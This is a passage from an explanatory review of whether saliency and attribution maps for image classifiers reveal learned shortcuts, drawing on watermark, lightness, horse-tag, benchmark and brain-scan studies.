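| IG | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | same | same |
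| The photograph itself | 1.40 / 0.97 | same | same |

RIW was roughly 2 when the test image had the watermark and roughly 1 when it didn't, for every kind of training. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Across all the networks, whether the test image had the watermark explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in RIW. Among networks trained with a watermark, whether it was informative explained only 2% to 3% of the variation.

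Those last percentages understate the effect of training because they include test images without a watermark, where RIW was close to 1 for both kinds of network. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised RIW by 1.10 if the network had learned to use the watermark and by 0.79 if the watermark had been uninformative during training, a difference of about 40%. With IG, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network learned, but it is hard to use in practice. Someone auditing a single network has no second network to compare it with, and would see a highlighted watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

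Training explained more of the variation, 10% to 33%, when networks trained with an uninformative watermark were compared with networks trained without watermarks. RIW was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues also note that the maps closely resemble the output of the Laplace filter. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly describes guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM as essentially edge detectors. But RIW is a single ratio, so two maps can have the same RIW and still differ everywhere outside the watermark.

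The researchers also extracted the pattern that accounted for most of the variation among the maps of 1,440 watermarked photographs. The watermark was visible in this pattern for every method and every kind of training. This is weaker evidence than the RIW scores. The watermark was in the same place in every photograph, whereas the animals' positions varied, so the watermark would stand out here even if its scores were modest.

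### Swapping the codes for bright and dark

The watermark makes pixels brighter and adds edges, and either could explain the high RIW. To find out which, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with white encoded as 0 and black as 1. The pictures look the same and have the same edges, but the watermark now lowers the pixel values instead of raising them. The networks classified about as well as before.

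| Method | Effect of the watermark on RIW, white = 1 | Effect on RIW, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε | rises | falls |
| IG, trained with watermarks | rises | falls |
| IG, trained without watermarks | rises | no visible change |
| Deconvolution, LRP-αβ | rises | rises |
| Laplace filter | rises | rises |
| The photograph itself | rises | falls |

Clark and colleagues conclude that for most methods the scores follow raw pixel intensity more than edges, with deconvolution and LRP-αβ as the exceptions.

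The methods whose results reversed all measure contributions relative to zero. Clark and colleagues specify a baseline of zeros for Gradient SHAP and use the Captum library's default for IG, which is also zeros. The baseline was therefore black in the original encoding and white in the inverted one, the same change of reference colour that altered the MNIST maps. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gradient there has a size of 0.2 with and without the watermark in both encodings. Gradient × input then rises from 0.10 to 0.18 in the original encoding. In the inverted encoding, the pixel's value falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the product falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

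The watermark is equally bright in both encodings, so the reversal shows that these methods give high scores to pixels far from the baseline rather than to bright pixels as such. If the baseline had stayed black, which has a value of 1 in the inverted encoding, IG would probably have given the watermark a high score again.

The three methods are also not fully independent, so their agreement is closer to one result than to three. With a single baseline of zeros, Gradient SHAP samples points on the same path that IG averages over, which explains why their RIW scores are almost equal. LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network.

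A rough calculation suggests that the multiplier accounts for most of the increase in IG's RIW in the networks trained on watermarked images. The watermark raised the photograph's own RIW from 0.97 to 1.40, a factor of 1.44. For IG on the same cat photographs, the factor was 1.70 with an informative watermark in training, 1.67 with an uninformative one and 2.09 with none. Dividing by 1.44 leaves about 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4. This would be exact only if the gradients' sizes were unrelated to brightness, but the gradients seem to have contributed more in the networks trained without watermarks. That would also explain why IG showed no visible change for those networks in the inverted encoding, as larger gradients could offset the smaller pixel values.

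Deconvolution has no such multiplier. It ignores which ReLUs were on, so the photograph affects its map only through max pooling, which sends the signal back to the position of the largest value in each block. An edge can change which value is largest, but brightening a whole region often does not.

### Lighter and darker photographs

The second study changed the whole image instead of one area. Clark and colleagues collected 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large set of labelled everyday scenes. They converted each pixel from red, green and blue values to hue, lightness and saturation, each scaled from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the lightness to average a third in darkened photographs, a half in normal ones and two thirds in brightened ones.

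In the informative training set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The last set had only normal photographs. Networks trained on the informative set relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC was 96.8 on similar data but 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

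The measure this time was the relative importance of lightness (RIL), which is the lightness channel's total score divided by the average total score of the three channels. It ranges from 0 to 3, and a value of 1 means that lightness gets an equal share.

For every method except deconvolution, RIL was lower on darkened photographs and higher on brightened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Multiplying by the input is enough to produce this pattern, even if the network has learned nothing about lightness. If the gradients are the same size in all three channels, and hue and saturation both average 0.5, gradient × input gives an RIL of 0.75 for a darkened photograph, 1 for a normal one and 1.2 for a brightened one.

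Training had some influence. The gap between dark and bright photographs was wider for the networks that had learned to use lightness, especially with LRP-αβ.

Deconvolution followed what the network had learned much more closely. Its RIL did not noticeably change with lightness when lightness had been uninformative or constant in training. When lightness had been a clue, RIL was slightly higher for both darkened and brightened photographs, and both were in fact evidence for a class. Still, deconvolution highlighted the watermark for every kind of network in the first study, so it does not reliably show what a network has learned.

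Hue causes another problem for the multiplier. It is an angle on a colour wheel, so 0 and 0.99 are almost the same red. If hue is measured from zero, a pixel with hue 0 gets no score from its hue, while a nearly identical pixel with hue 0.99 can get a large one.

### Is a highlighted watermark a mistake?

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image mainly determine these maps, largely regardless of the model. Their measurements support this for RIW and RIL, but this does not mean that every highlight on an uninformative watermark is wrong.

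The networks trained without watermarks had the highest RIW, and the watermark did affect their output. Their AUC dropped from 89.8 on clean photographs to 87.1 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 84.7 when most dogs and few cats had it. The larger drop in the second case suggests that the watermark tended to push the output towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark is therefore at least partly correct about these networks, even though they never saw it in training.

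The networks trained with an uninformative watermark are harder to explain in this way. Their AUC was nearly the same with and without it, yet IG gave them an RIW of about 1.7. They may use the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect. For example, one pixel might contain the animal's brightness plus the watermark's, and another only the watermark's. Subtracting the second value from the first recovers the animal's brightness, so the network should give weight to both pixels, although the second alone is unrelated to the class. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Clark and colleagues accept that good models use suppressors, but they want a map to highlight only inputs that are statistically associated with the class, because they aim to detect shortcuts. Highlighting the watermark is misleading by that standard, though it may accurately describe the network's arithmetic.

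IG from a black baseline also cannot isolate the effect of adding a watermark. A better baseline would be the same photograph without the watermark, just as a healthy version of a patient's scan is a better baseline for locating disease. RIW would then be uninformative, because only the watermark's pixels could have nonzero scores, but the sum of the scores would show whether the watermark favoured "dog", favoured "cat" or made no difference.

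Taking absolute values removes the signs of the pixel scores. Suppose that 100 watermark pixels each score +0.01 in one network, while in another, half score +0.01 and half score −0.01. The watermark adds 1 to the first network's output and nothing to the second's. If the two maps are the same outside the watermark, both networks still have the same RIW. A signed comparison might therefore have separated the networks more clearly.

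RIW also doesn't account for the animals, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the cat or dog may have received as much attention as the watermark, or more. They used one simple type of network in each study and kept the methods' default settings. They didn't test the raw gradient or GradCAM, and since neither multiplies by pixel values, the colour-inversion result can't be assumed to apply to them.

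### The horse photographs

The watermark experiment was partly a response to a famous success for saliency maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs that recognised horses about equally well. For one of them, the LRP map of a horse photograph was strongest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

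Clark and colleagues think LRP might have highlighted the tag simply because it stood out, whether or not the classifier used it. That is a fair warning against using the heatmap alone as evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it detected a horse. These tests show that the classifier relied on the tag, whatever the reason for the highlight.

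The classifier was also a linear model rather than a neural network. Its input was a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, that summarised the directions of edges in small patches of a greyscale image. LRP's "flat" rule then spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels. This last step therefore did not involve multiplying by pixel brightness, the most likely explanation for much of Clark and colleagues' result.

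The other classifier, a deep network, shows that a visible tag is not always prominent in an LRP map. Its map of the same photograph highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed neither the map nor the prediction. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP-αβ settings as this analysis, but they trained small networks from scratch, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. This difference might explain the different results, as might the size and brightness of the marks.

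Lapuschkin and colleagues later found a shortcut in the deep network too. They had made photographs square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced strips of plain blue sky. An algorithm then sorted the LRP maps into groups, and one group consisted of aeroplane pictures with highlighted strips. Changing this padding strongly affected the network's output. A strip of plain sky has hardly any edges, so an edge detector would not have found this shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still describes this kind of grouping as a way to reveal a model's strategies. Clark and colleagues' results are a reason to confirm each apparent strategy by editing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

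Their experiment with the video game Breakout held the images fixed and changed only the network. They saved a game-playing network at 200 stages of training, computed LRP maps for the same recorded frames at each stage, and scored the maps with a measure of the same form as RIW. The ball became important early in training, then the paddle. From about the 40th stage to the 80th, the score for the gaps at the sides of the brick wall also rose, as the network learned to dig tunnels there. Brightness and edges cannot explain the rise, because the frames never changed. The raw gradient did not respond to the tunnels at all, so the experiment shows that LRP maps followed what the network learned, but not that saliency maps in general do.

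### Marks that a network must use or does not use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM on networks that had to use a deliberate change to the images. They randomly labeled photographs of two similar bird species, then altered only those with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of a region. Since the birds no longer predicted the label, a network with over 95% accuracy had to rely almost entirely on the altered region, so a correct map would place nearly all of its score there.

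None of the methods did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions. On average, it placed 69% of the score in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. This share should have risen as the networks relied more on the clue during training, but it clearly rose only for SHAP with watermarks. The maps also detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although a missing watermark was equally good evidence for the negative label.

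In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked for false alarms as well as the missed clues that Zhou and colleagues looked for. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of hands and knees and a tag to photographs of dogs. They counted a network as not relying on the tag if adding it moved fewer than 10% of images from other classes into the tag's class. They then scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

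| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: does not rely | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: does not rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the maps were somewhat closer to the ideal when the network relied on the tag. On the dog photographs there was little difference, and the raw gradient's maps were closer when the network did not rely on the tag. Multiplying by brightness can't explain the raw gradient's result, because the raw gradient doesn't include that step. Some of the similarity may come from blank areas that match in both maps, and a network can respond to a tag without changing its prediction. Even so, someone looking at the map for a dog photograph could not have told whether the network relied on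 the tag.

An earlier benchmark gave more favorable results for the two methods that Clark and colleagues left out. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), GradCAM and the raw gradient were the least likely to produce false positives. However, the raw gradient scored poorly on a measure of how much maps change when a feature's importance to the network changes.

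These studies mostly compare networks that use a clue with networks that don't. *Hide and Seek* (2026) instead trains a series of classifiers, with a coloured block planted in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each class's training images. It then checks whether the scores of real visual concepts fall as the classifiers depend more on the block. This could show whether an attribution method tracks the degree of reliance, and the same networks would suit a test of pixel-level maps.

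### Brain scans in which the target does not stand out

Marks added to an image have the drawback of being conspicuous. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* avoided this by leaving about 45,000 brain scans unaltered and changing what the networks had to predict. The targets included the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and the thickness of a particular fold. The researchers first removed the part of each target that measurements of other regions could predict, so that what remained depended almost entirely on one region. When they deleted that region from the scans, the networks' predictions became nearly useless.

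SmoothGrad consistently highlighted the right region, even when that region had low contrast. The scans were all the same kind of image, so a map driven only by edges or brightness could not have moved from one target to another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported a similar result for the raw gradient and guided backpropagation in an earlier test with several objects in one picture.

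GradCAM's maps were often diffuse or in the wrong place, and the usual versions of LRP highlighted regions unrelated to the target. LRP seemed to highlight high-contrast borders, such as those of the fluid-filled ventricles. The researchers suspect that the αβ rule causes this, which would fit the colour-inversion test, where LRP-αβ responded to the watermark like an edge detector. Gradient × input performed well, which suggests that multiplying by the input doesn't always ruin a map. The researchers still preferred SmoothGrad, because a value of zero in these scans means tissue outside the brain or a scanning fault, and neither is a sensible reference.

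The ranking reversed on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where LRP and GradCAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Objects in photographs usually have clear outlines, so a method that favours edges will often highlight the object for the wrong reason, as Clark and colleagues warn.

SmoothGrad's success on the brain scans seems to conflict with its false alarms on the X-rays. A possible explanation is that the networks that did not rely on the X-ray tag had never seen it in training and so had not learned to ignore it, much like the cat-and-dog networks trained without watermarks, whereas the brain scans contained nothing new to the networks. One could test this by training a network on X-rays in which the tag appears equally often in every class and then repeating the SmoothGrad comparison.
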